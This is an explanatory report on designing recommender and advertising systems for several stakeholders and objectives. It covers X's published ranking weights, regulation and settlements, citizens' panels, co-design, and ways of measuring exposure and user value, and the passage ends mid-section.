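# Designing Recommender and Advertising Systems for Several Stakeholders and Objectives: Methods and Limits

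## How feeds and adverts are chosen, and who is affected

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, such as posts in a social media feed, videos on a streaming service, products in an online shop or articles in a news app. Recommender systems exist because these services offer more items than anyone could look through. Advertising systems choose which paid messages appear on the same screens, who sees them and in what position.

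Most of these systems score each candidate item and show the items that score highest. On commercial platforms, the score usually combines expected revenue with predicted engagement, meaning user actions the platform can observe, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The results affect many more people than the users whose actions feed the score. A small publisher can lose most of its readers after a change to a ranking formula, and a false rumour that spreads on an app can harm someone who has never opened it. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have looked for ways to build recommenders that pursue several aims for several groups.

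### The ranking pipeline

Running a large prediction model on millions of posts every time someone opens an app would take too long and cost too much, so engineers divide the work into stages. The "For You" feed on the social network X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually well-documented example because the company has released code for it several times. The README file (introductory documentation) for the version dated 15 May describes the stages (X, 2026).

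The system first gathers candidate posts. One component, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts. It converts the user's history and each post into separate lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. According to Meta's *Ranking and content*, Facebook's Feed starts from a similar mix of posts from people the user is already connected with and people the user may not yet know.

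Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words. The remaining posts go to a ranking model, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from the open release of Grok-1. For each post, the model estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions. Eleven suggest interest, such as liking, replying, reposting or following the author. The other four suggest annoyance: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, or reporting the post.

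A formula called the value model combines these predictions into a single score, which the system uses to sort the posts. A last check removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, reports that the system starts with a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring, and shows 35 in the feed. It keeps 15 extra because some posts may fail the last check.

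Adverts go into the feed last, and on most large platforms an auction picks them. X's default code then separates the ranked posts that are safe for a brand to appear beside from those that are not, and it can reorder the unpaid posts so that each advert appears beside suitable ones. Advertisers' preferences can therefore affect the order of the unpaid posts as well as the paid slots.

### The value model

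X's value model is a weighted sum over all the predicted actions:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour. People at the company choose the weights, and they cannot work out what the weights should be by making the model more accurate.

Suppose a system counts only likes and replies, and gives a like a weight of 0.5. Post A is a provocative political remark that the user has a 4% chance of liking and a 2% chance of replying to. Post B is a friend's holiday photo, with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply.

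| | Post A (remark) | Post B (photograph) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply weight 13.5 | 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.02 = **0.290** | 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235 |
| Reply weight 5 | 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.120 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = **0.150** |

The remark comes first under the higher reply weight and the photograph under the lower one, although the posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both rows. The order flips at a reply weight of 8. The probabilities are invented, but both reply weights are real. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's recommender, reports that X's reply weight was 13.5 in its 2023 weights and 5 in those it published in August 2026. The study concentrates on this step of the pipeline because a platform can change it easily.

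Negative weights work the same way. In August 2026, X gave a report a weight of −234. If the user had a one-in-2,000 chance of reporting post A, its score would fall by 0.117, which would leave almost nothing of the score in the second row of the table.

### X's published scorer

Whether outsiders could look up these weights has depended on the date. Twitter disclosed them in 2023, soon after it first opened its code. The figures included −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report, as PostEverywhere, a seller of social media tools, lists them from Twitter's documentation of that April. Platforms change such figures often, and Twitter had already revised the file once by the time of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

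On 10 January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release of the algorithm's source code, and X announced it on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The 2023 ranker used features that engineers defined by hand, such as whether a post contained an image or how many followers its author had. In the new ranker, the transformer replaced these hand-defined features. The ranker still computes a weighted sum, but X omitted the weights from the release, which was the main complaint in heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The May release added a small working version of the model and the code for placing adverts. Its README shows the weights in the formula only as symbols, and helloai noted in *X just open sourced its algorithm* that the constants were in a module X had left out.

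X published its weights for user actions on 13 August 2026, so articles from the first half of the year that call them secret were correct when they appeared. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply, a quotation or a private message, and 20 for copying the link. The negative weights are −31.2 for a block, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report.

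X's weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a correction to the code the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence. The weights are therefore hard to read as a statement of what X values, since part of each number only corrects for how rare the action is.

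*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several rules that then adjust the sum, some of which serve aims other than engagement. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%, which stops one prolific account from filling the feed. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to about fifteenth or sixteenth place, which gives newcomers some exposure, meaning the share of attention that an item or its maker can expect from its position in the rankings. Another rule favours conversation between acquaintances by raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 on the original posts of users who follow each other.

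The weights have continued to change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user named Mick interprets a later release, from late November or after, as weighting a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72. In a March 2023 post that *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reproduces, Musk said that open code would let any interested person work out with reasonable accuracy what users would probably see. The published code only partly makes this possible. Mick could not confirm that one of the new rules was in force, because the final switch for it was missing from the public files.

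### Stakeholders

A stakeholder is a person or group that affects what the system shows or is affected by it. When a news app recommends a local newspaper's article about a restaurant that failed a hygiene inspection, for example, the stakeholders include the app's operator, the newspaper, the reader and the restaurant.

The reader is a consumer, who receives the recommendation. The newspaper is a provider, which supplies items and needs exposure for them. An advertiser whose banner runs beside the article is also a provider, but pays for its place. The company behind the app is the platform, which has its own interests in revenue, reputation and staying within the law. Upstream stakeholders are people whose work the newspaper passes on, such as a freelance reporter and a photographer. They may have no dealings with the app but gain or lose with the article's reach. Downstream stakeholders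 are people who live with the reader's choices, such as the friends for whom she now books a table somewhere else. The restaurant's owner and staff are third parties, who can lose customers because of the recommendation even if they have never used the app.

One person can hold several of these roles. Most people who post on X also read it, so a rule that spreads exposure more widely may help someone as an author but irritate them as a reader.

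The idea of a business with several "sides" comes from economics. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003), analysed businesses such as payment card networks, which must attract two groups at once because each joins only if the other does. Such a business must decide how to divide its charges between the sides as well as how much to charge in total, which is why cardholders often pay little while shops pay the fees. A recommender divides attention in a comparable way. But for years researchers judged recommenders mainly by how well they predicted the tastes of the person receiving the list, except in areas such as online dating and recruitment, where both people have to agree to a match. In 2017 Himan Abdollahpouri, Robin Burke and Bamshad Mobasher named the wider problem in *Recommender Systems as Multistakeholder Environments*.

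### Many objectives, many stakeholders

An objective is a result that somebody wants from the system, such as satisfied users or fair exposure for small publishers. A system can have many objectives and still answer to only one stakeholder. X's formula weighs fifteen or more outcomes against each other, but one company chose the outcomes and set the weights. The same is true of a video service that balances tonight's viewing time against next month's subscriptions. Conversely, two record labels may share one objective, exposure for their artists, and still conflict because a playlist has only one first place.

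The same mathematics for combining several numbers into one applies in all these cases. When there are several stakeholders, someone must also decide who may set the weights, which the mathematics does not determine.

Some options can be ruled out before anyone decides how to weigh the competing objectives. For example, a news app might have three ranking policies to choose from. A ranking policy is the complete rule for ordering items, including its value model and all its adjustments. For each policy, the app measures how many readers say the feed was worth their time and what share of total exposure goes to small publishers.

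| Policy | Satisfied readers | Exposure of small publishers |
|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 10% |
| Q | 66% | 20% |
| R | 64% | 15% |

Q does better than R on both measures, so anyone who cares only about these two can discard R. P and Q are both Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. All the Pareto-optimal options form the Pareto frontier.

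Choosing between P and Q requires a judgement, because moving from P to Q lowers reader satisfaction by four points and raises small publishers' exposure by ten. A weighted sum expresses this judgement as a number. Q scores higher than P only if a point of exposure counts for more than 0.4 of a point of satisfaction. R scores lower than Q at any positive weights.

The frontier depends on which objectives are compared. If R earned the most from adverts, adding revenue as a third objective would make R Pareto-optimal too, and with enough objectives nearly every option is Pareto-optimal. A Pareto-optimal policy is also not necessarily fair. A policy that gave small publishers no exposure would be on the frontier if it satisfied readers better than any other.

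### Why engagement is the default

Platforms record engagement with everything they show, within seconds and at almost no cost, whereas a survey reaches a tiny fraction of users. Ranking by engagement also tends to raise retention, the share of users who keep coming back. More visits mean more chances to show adverts, and a company will find it hard to keep a ranking that drives users away, even if it has good reasons for using it.

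Ranking by engagement is a problem because people also engage with things they do not value. A reply can express anger or interest, and X's formula gives both the same weight. Critics and regulators have linked engagement ranking to the spread of false claims, to hostile and divisive politics, and to compulsive use, especially among teenagers. Advertising systems have also been accused of delivering job and housing adverts unevenly by sex or race, even when the advertiser did not request it.

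*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used 1,120 automated accounts to compare X's For You feed with its chronological Following feed during the 2024 US presidential election. For You contained significantly more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning material. Accounts posing as left-leaning users got 80.3% more toxic content in For You than in Following, while there was no significant difference for those posing as right-leaning users. Automated accounts can record what a feed serves, but not how it affects the people who read it.

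Creators learn to make content that the formula ranks highly. According to Mick's reading, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click, with a note that predicted replies to a post labelled as reply bait do not count towards its ranking.

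## Deciding which objectives count, and on whose authority

A company can normally change what its feed rewards without anyone's permission, as X did when it cut the weight of a reply. It cannot avoid choosing what to reward, because every way of ordering posts favours somebody. DiResta and Kramer (2026) point out in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that even a purely chronological feed gives the most exposure to whoever posts most often.

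### What makes an objective legitimate

An objective is democratically legitimated if its authority comes from a law, a public mandate or a representative process, and not from the platform's preference alone. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that the key feature of democracy is continuing responsiveness to the preferences of citizens, "considered as political equals". By this standard, the people affected by a ranking objective must have had some influence over it, on equal terms, and must be able to change it later.

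Treating clicks as votes does not fully meet this standard. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Building democracy into recommender systems will require new tools and frameworks* reports that Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has said all recommender systems are voting systems in some sense. But heavy users cast far more votes than occasional ones, people who never open the app cast none, and nobody voted on how much a click should count.

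The test applies to how people chose an objective, not to its content. *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026) argues that platforms should optimise for democratic values such as political equality, and proposes "recommendation floors" to give political speakers a more equal chance of being heard. A company that adopted such floors on its own initiative would be pursuing a democratic value without democratic authority, whereas a parliament would have full authority even to reject them.

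No real procedure fully passes the test. Ovadya (2024), in *Democracy as Approximation*, argues that elections, referendums and deliberative panels all approximate an unreachable ideal. The possible sources of authority therefore differ in how nearly they pass, and also in how much guidance they give an engineer.

| Source | Who decides | How binding it is | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|---|
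| Legislation | Elected lawmakers, then regulators | Regulators can fine companies that break it | Mostly broad goals, with a few exact requirements |
| Court settlement | Government lawyers and the company, with a judge's approval | A court can enforce it, but only against that company | Exact about features and deadlines |
| Public mandate | Government or parliament, then the organisation's board | Binding on that organisation | Broad purposes |
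| Representative panel | A random sample of the public or of users | Advisory, unless a company or a law commits to the result | Depends on the question |

### Legislation

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance, but need not publish numerical weights. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, it must let users switch between them from the feed itself.

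Article 38 adds that very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one option for each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The company decides how that option ranks posts, for example by date or overall popularity.

Article 26 requires platforms to let users see who is behind an advert, who paid for it and the main reasons it reached them. It also bans platforms from targeting adverts by profiling people on sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. Article 28 bans all adverts based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

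Articles 34 and 35 come closest to setting objectives. A very large platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being. The assessment must cover the design of recommender systems and the selection of adverts. The platform must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, such as changing its algorithms. Independent auditors check compliance every year.

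These duties do not specify how a platform should weigh one risk against another. Suppose a video service finds that demoting unproven medical claims would cut viewing of dangerous advice by 30%, but would also cut the audience of legitimate patient groups by 5%. The DSA protects both public health and freedom of expression, and the service must pay particular attention to fundamental rights when it chooses its measures. But the Act does not specify how much of one to give up for the other, and a milder demotion might also count as reasonable and proportionate. The company therefore has to consider both objectives and choose a point on the Pareto frontier itself, subject to the regulator's view of what is proportionate.

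The legal scholar Rachel Griffin sees this choice as political as well as technical. In *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, Griffin (2025) writes that the systemic risks that companies assess refer to vaguely defined and contestable values, and that the company makes the first judgement about what they mean. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* describes such assessments as unknown territory for companies, academics and regulators. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, recounts that after the first round of reports, the European Commission and national regulators spent a year reviewing them to find the most prominent and recurrent risks, which ranged from foreign interference to counterfeit goods.

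A duty to reduce risk also leaves out much of what a recommender has to do. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, give the example of a news recommender that must not promote false information. That requirement excludes some articles but doesn't determine which of the thousands of accurate ones to select.

Other countries have written more specific rules. In its codes under the Online Safety Act, the UK regulator Ofcom calls on services to keep pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and to give some other harmful material, such as violent content, less prominence. A complete exclusion is easier to write into a rule than a trade-off because the rule doesn't have to specify how much weight each objective gets.

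China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, go much further in directing what people see. Services must promote "mainstream values" and give suitable content prominent positions on home pages and trending lists. Services able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Some provisions, such as the right to switch off personalisation, resemble European ones. The objectives have the force of law, but they fail Dahl's test because the agencies that wrote them do not answer to a competitively elected government.

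### Mandated ranking and the US Constitution

American lawmakers have less room to prescribe a ranking, because the First Amendment protects private speakers from the government. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts, after complaints that the companies suppressed conservative views. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without finally deciding whether either law was valid, because those courts had not examined the full range of services and activities the laws covered.

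Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless gave strong guidance. When a platform selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, its choices are expressive, much like a newspaper editor's. A state may not override them merely because it wants a better balance of views. A law that made Facebook give each political party equal exposure would therefore probably fail in court, even if a large majority of voters supported it. A law that required bridging (ranking that favours items valued by people who usually disagree) might fail too.

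The Court's majority left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion. If courts give such feeds less protection, a company that ranks purely by predicted engagement could be easier to regulate than one that builds its own values into the formula.

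Rules that apply regardless of what a post says are more likely to survive a court challenge. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of a California law restricting personalised feeds for minors, although it blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default.

### Courts and settlements

A company can agree to terms that a legislature might struggle to impose. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in California, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general of US states, territories and the District of Columbia. They had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage excessive use by children and teenagers, and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion but admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brought the potential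 total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

The terms are much more concrete than the DSA's risk duties. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists a general limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, a block on access from midnight to 6 a.m., fewer notifications at night and during school hours, and stronger age checks. Meta must also hide like counts and offer teenagers a non-personalised feed. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, the court entered the judgment on the day the parties filed it, so the deadlines run from 27 August and the new feed option is due in late December.

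The effect on ranking may be small. Teenagers have to choose the new feed themselves, and most people leave default settings alone, so an optional feed probably does less than changing the standard one would. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, also objects that Meta can keep using behavioural data to work out how to hold teenagers' attention. In its view, the system that causes the harm remains largely intact.

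The settlement has some democratic authority, since voters elect most state attorneys general. But the parties negotiated the terms, and teenagers, parents and creators had no vote on them. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, stresses that such settlements are compromises. They show what the parties could accept, which may differ from what the public would choose.

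A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. Meta has a commercial interest in saying so, but the problem is real for any rule that covers only one company in a competitive market.

### Public mandates

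Public-service broadcasters already have objectives when they start building a recommender. The BBC's Royal Charter, for example, requires it to provide impartial news, support learning, and serve the diverse communities of the UK's nations and regions. The government prepares each charter after a public consultation, Parliament debates it, and the Crown formally grants it. Each charter expires, the present one at the end of 2027, so the public and its representatives have a regular chance to revise the BBC's purposes.

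A public broadcaster's mandate has a better claim to legitimacy than a company's mission statement, but it is almost as hard to turn into a formula. An engineer cannot work out from a duty to support learning whether a documentary should appear above a popular drama for someone who usually watches dramas. Broadcasters' staff have to make those judgements when they build their systems.

*Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes that a representative sample of a country's citizens rate news stories for civic value, and that recommenders use these scores in their rankings. The method would look for different civic outlooks and could produce several sets of scores, so that the majority's view does not erase a minority's. The scores would supplement experts' labels. The paper acknowledges the usual weaknesses of surveys, for example that respondents may give the answer that sounds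 most respectable.

### Representative panels

Most people affected by social media do not live under a charter that covers it. In an October 2021 working paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology governance, proposed that platforms instead adapt the citizens' assembly, in which a randomly selected group of ordinary people studies a public issue and recommends what to do. Ovadya calls this a platform assembly. According to the paper's abstract (reproduced in Equality by Lot, 2022), chief executives now make decisions about the speech of billions of people under heavy pressure from partisan and authoritarian governments.

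*Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) describes citizens' assemblies, whose organisers select members partly at random and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as gender, ethnic origin and social class. Members learn about the subject, then deliberate and usually vote on recommendations. The random draw gives people who would never attend a public meeting a chance to take part, so the method comes closer to Dahl's political equality than an open consultation does.

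A platform assembly could address questions that a company has reason to avoid deciding alone. In a 2022 talk, *Towards Platform Democracy*, Ovadya gave political adverts as an example, and said one motivation was to let people decide for themselves whether ranking systems should help bridge divides.

Better personal settings might be a simpler solution, but they cannot resolve every dispute. DiResta and Kramer report that MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, lets people set how much the ranking favours engaging posts and how much it favours constructive ones, and had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026. The Belfer Center paper argues, however, that if sensational content divides a whole country, someone who filters it out still lives in that country. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) suggests a daily ballot, a lighter form of collective control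 than an assembly, in which users choose temporary priorities for the feed, such as boosting local news. A ballot would be cheap to run and could reach everyone, but its voters would select themselves and have little time to study the consequences.

Meta has run the largest experiments with panels, which it calls community forums. Its *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) presented them as a new way to make decisions. After a pilot on climate misinformation, the company held at least three larger forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The details below come from *Community forums*, a copy of Meta's own list.

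| Date | Participants | Question |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 6,488 people in 32 countries | How far are platform owners responsible for protecting people from bullying and harassment in the metaverse (shared virtual spaces)? |
| October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users? |
| October 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How should AI agents provide proactive, personalised experiences, and how should agents and users interact? |

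The forums use deliberative polling, in which participants answer the same survey before and after discussing the subject in small groups, so the organisers can see how opinions change once people know more. Stanford publishes the results, and Meta passes the findings to its teams to "inform product and policy decisions". That commitment is weaker than the 2022 announcement suggested, because Meta can consider a finding and then do something else. None of the three questions asked how Facebook or Instagram should rank posts.

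### Objections and replies

Governments could use ranking objectives to control speech, as China's rules show. The DSA reduces this risk by letting platforms choose the specific measures they take, even in a crisis, when Article 36 lets the Commission demand action against a serious threat to public security or health. But a company that fears a fine may still suppress more lawful speech than the law requires. The law's vagueness frustrates engineers, but it is partly a safeguard, because a law detailed enough to fix the weights would give a government more influence over which opinions people see.

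Panels avoid that danger but have no power to enforce their conclusions. Citizens' assemblies convened by governments have the same weakness. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but his government then dropped or weakened many of them. Ireland gave its assembly's conclusions more force by holding a referendum on abortion, which changed the constitution in 2018. Platforms have no equivalent of a referendum, but a company could promise in advance to adopt a panel's decision within agreed limits, or to publish its reasons for rejecting it. A law could also require this.

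Stray notes that platforms try thousands of changes to their recommenders every year, and no group of ordinary citizens could review them all. Even a panel with binding powers could more realistically set objectives and limits for engineers than rule on each change.

Critics also worry that the platform frames the agenda. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research finding that citizens' panels deliberate well, can overcome polarization and are not easily swayed by how elites frame an issue. But good deliberation does not help with questions the company never asks, and Meta chose to consult people about the metaverse and chatbots. The remedy is to let someone else set the agenda. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council picks the topics for later assemblies, and a regulator or a users' petition could do the same for a platform.

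Deciding whom a global platform should represent is harder. *Metaverse Community Forum*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, concludes that its 32-country event proved global deliberation "entirely feasible". The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped to run Meta's forums, also says they are feasible and produce actionable recommendations. Both organisations are judging their own work, but the attendance figures support their claims of feasibility.

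Even when a forum is feasible, someone must decide who should count. The forum averaged about 200 participants per country, enough to estimate a national opinion to within roughly seven percentage points if the sample were perfectly random. If Brazilians and Germans disagreed about a ranking rule, the organisers would have to decide whether to weight countries or people equally, and whether to count people who do not use the service. A platform could hold separate panels and apply different rules in each country, which would respect national differences but would not work well for posts that cross borders.

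### Co-design and consultation

Meta's participants discussed questions that the company had already written. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, want to involve people earlier. They observe that designers usually come up with the idea for a recommender, test it on existing data and then try it on users. Users mainly evaluate the system, often without knowing it, in experiments that compare clicks under two versions. Users can reject a version by ignoring it, but they cannot tell the company that it is solving the wrong problem.

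In co-design, affected people help define the problem, and the group may conclude that it does not need a recommender. In Ekstrand and colleagues' example of music streaming, listeners may want to know when their favourite artists release something new, artists may want the system to stop favouring their old hits, and the platform needs enough profit to survive. The participants would then help decide which items qualify, what data the system may use, whether people can opt out, and what the formula should maximise.

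The idea comes from Scandinavian trade unions, which wanted workers to have a say in the technology that employers were introducing. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a range of involvement. It begins with consultation, in which designers informally ask people for their opinions. At the next level, people contribute to decisions. At the level called participation, they guide the design and can define the agenda. In full co-production, they have an equal say over the project's goals and results, including whether the evaluation justifies launching the system. By this standard, Meta's forums were a large and careful form of consultation, because the company kept control of the question and the decision.

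Unlike a randomly selected panel, a co-design group may not represent everyone with a stake in the system. Organisers usually recruit its members because the system affects them, so they may know a great deal about the problem without being able to speak for others. Ten musicians who help to design a playlist have no mandate from other musicians, let alone from listeners. Organisers could combine the two methods by having a co-design group develop the options and a representative panel choose among them.

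Sharing control over a complicated system is also difficult. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that even experienced designers find evaluation measures hard to interpret. A participant can judge whether her own recommendations look sensible, but she cannot tell from them, however many lists she sees, whether the system treats all artists fairly. Nobody yet knows how to represent a global platform's users, sellers and other affected people in a design group of manageable size. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore expect co-design to begin with small systems that serve well-defined needs, such as a recommender that a group of artists commissions to help buyers find their work.

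## Turning each objective into something that can be measured

Laws, public mandates and panels usually state their objectives in general terms, so someone still has to decide what to count.

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) divides the decision about how to measure an objective into steps. A value is a general standard by which people judge what is good. An objective, which Burke and colleagues call a goal, serves a value, and a measure is a quantity that shows how close the system is to the goal.

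| Group | Value | Goal | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Well-being | People feel that they spent their time well | Share of users who say so in a survey after a session |
| Small publishers | Fairness | Readers get a real chance to see their articles | Small publishers' share of total exposure |
| Wider public | Civil debate | Political content is less hostile | Average hostility score of the political posts shown |

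Each step in turning an objective into a measure loses some of the objective's meaning. A user may call an evening of videos well spent and still regret the lost sleep, and two people who both want fairness may disagree about whether small publishers should get a fixed share of exposure. Burke and colleagues think that no single set of measures suits every recommender, and they advise designers to involve each stakeholder group in choosing its own measures.

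A ranking system also needs a number for every candidate post before the user sees it. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a broad goal such as keeping users entertained cannot supply one. Engineers therefore rank by a proxy, a measure that stands in for something they cannot observe directly. For time well spent, the proxy could be the predicted chance that a user would ask for more posts like this one. The survey after the session then shows whether ranking by the proxy worked.

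### Measuring exposure

Readers look at the top of a list more than at the bottom, so counting how often a publisher appears is not enough. A common solution, borrowed from the evaluation of search engines, gives each position a value that falls as the reader moves down:

exposure at position k = 1 / log₂(k + 1)

A publisher's share is the sum for its own positions divided by the sum for the whole list. Here is a list of five articles, two of them from small publishers:

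| Position | Publisher | Exposure | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | 1.000 | 33.9% |
| 2 | Large | 0.631 | 21.4% |
| 3 | Small | 0.500 | 17.0% |
| 4 | Large | 0.431 | 14.6% |
| 5 | Small | 0.387 | 13.1% |

Small publishers supply 40% of the articles but get 30.1% of the exposure. Swapping the first and third articles would raise these publishers' share of the exposure to 47.0%. To compare two ranking policies, the app would add up these figures over all the lists it shows.

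The result depends heavily on the formula. If half the readers stopped after each article, the positions would be worth 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the small publishers' share of the original list would be only 16.1%. A platform should estimate how quickly attention falls down the list from its own users' behaviour. A brief test that shows some articles in random order helps because it separates the effect of position from the effect of quality.

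Exposure gives a publisher a chance to earn income but does not guarantee it. For a record label, Burke and colleagues list revenue, consumption trends and user feedback as further measures. They also warn that the usual research data sets contain little or no information about providers, so a designer may have to collect it.

### Sources of measurement

| Source | What it captures | What it costs | What it misses |
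|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What users do with every item | Almost nothing, since platforms already record it | Their reasons, and everyone who does not use the service |
| Surveys about single items | Whether a user wants posts like this one | Interruptions for users, who seldom answer | Effects that build up over weeks, and effects on other people |
| Surveys about outcomes | How people feel or what they believe after a period of use | Large samples and long waits | Which posts made the difference |
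| Expert ratings | Qualities that users find hard to judge, such as accuracy | Paid time for every item | Most new items, and the views of non-experts |
| Language-model classifiers | Any quality that someone can describe in words, for every post | Computing for every post, and human ratings to check the results | Context outside the post, and disagreement between readers |

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences (what people do) and stated preferences (what they say they want). Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that the two can differ when the behavior measured is viewing time, because someone may finish a video out of enjoyment, fear or a wish to check whether it is true.

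Platforms have started to collect stated preferences in new ways. In October 2026, Meta introduced Facebook controls that let users describe their interests in their own words. This requires fewer resources than a survey, but Meta combines what users write with its existing signals.

### Inferring value from several behaviours

Behavioural data is so plentiful that researchers have tried to extract better information from it. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) treats value as a latent variable, something real that nobody can observe directly, just as psychologists treat intelligence. Its model estimates the probability that a user valued an item, given everything the user did with it.

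The method needs one behaviour, called the anchor, whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. Milli and her co-authors studied notifications on Twitter, where users could press a button marked "See less often". They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how to use the anchor to interpret the other behaviours. Suppose Twitter sends 10,000 notifications, and the designer assumes that users value half of them. Users press "See less often" 200 times. All 200 presses must come from the 5,000 notifications without value, so each press represents 25 of them. Users also reply to 300 notifications and press the button on six of these. Those six presses represent 150 notifications without value, so users valued an estimated half of the notifications they replied to.

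The same arithmetic gives an impossible result for clicks. If users click on 1,000 notifications and press the button on 60 of them, the 60 presses stand for 1,500 clicks without value, more than the total. The error comes from assuming that a click does not affect whether someone presses the button, when people often open a notification to find out what it is before they reject it.

To correct for this, the designer needs to know how often people click on notifications they do not value. Twitter had sent some notifications at random, and the researchers assumed that these had no value. If users clicked on 6% of these random notifications, then they would click on 300 of the 5,000 notifications without value. Each of the 60 presses then represents five clicks without value, and a click indicates value 70% of the time. Replies come after a click, so the same ratio applies to them. Their six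 presses represent 30 replies without value, and a reply indicates value 90% of the time.

The real model links more than a dozen behaviours in a network that records how they depend on each other. It also requires that the anchor is the last thing a user does with an item, and that a press means the same thing whatever the user did before it. The researchers fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. Their simplest version, which ignored all the links, produced impossible results like the one above.

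| Behaviour | Probability of value, simplest model | Probability of value, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | −1.19 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | −0.48 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Liking | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Reposting | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Staying for more than 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The full model puts the behaviours in a believable order without anyone setting weights by hand, and Twitter could refit it as habits changed. But several of its inputs are guesses. Some random notifications must have interested somebody, and Milli and colleagues call this part of the method a rough estimate. The model also gives a quotation a probability of 1.0, although people often quote a post to attack it. The researchers checked only whether the results fitted their expectations, and did not compare the results with what users said they valued.

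### Choosing which behaviours to weight

Most platforms keep the simpler weighted sum, partly because staff can understand and adjust it. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) shows how to set the weights from three properties of each behaviour.

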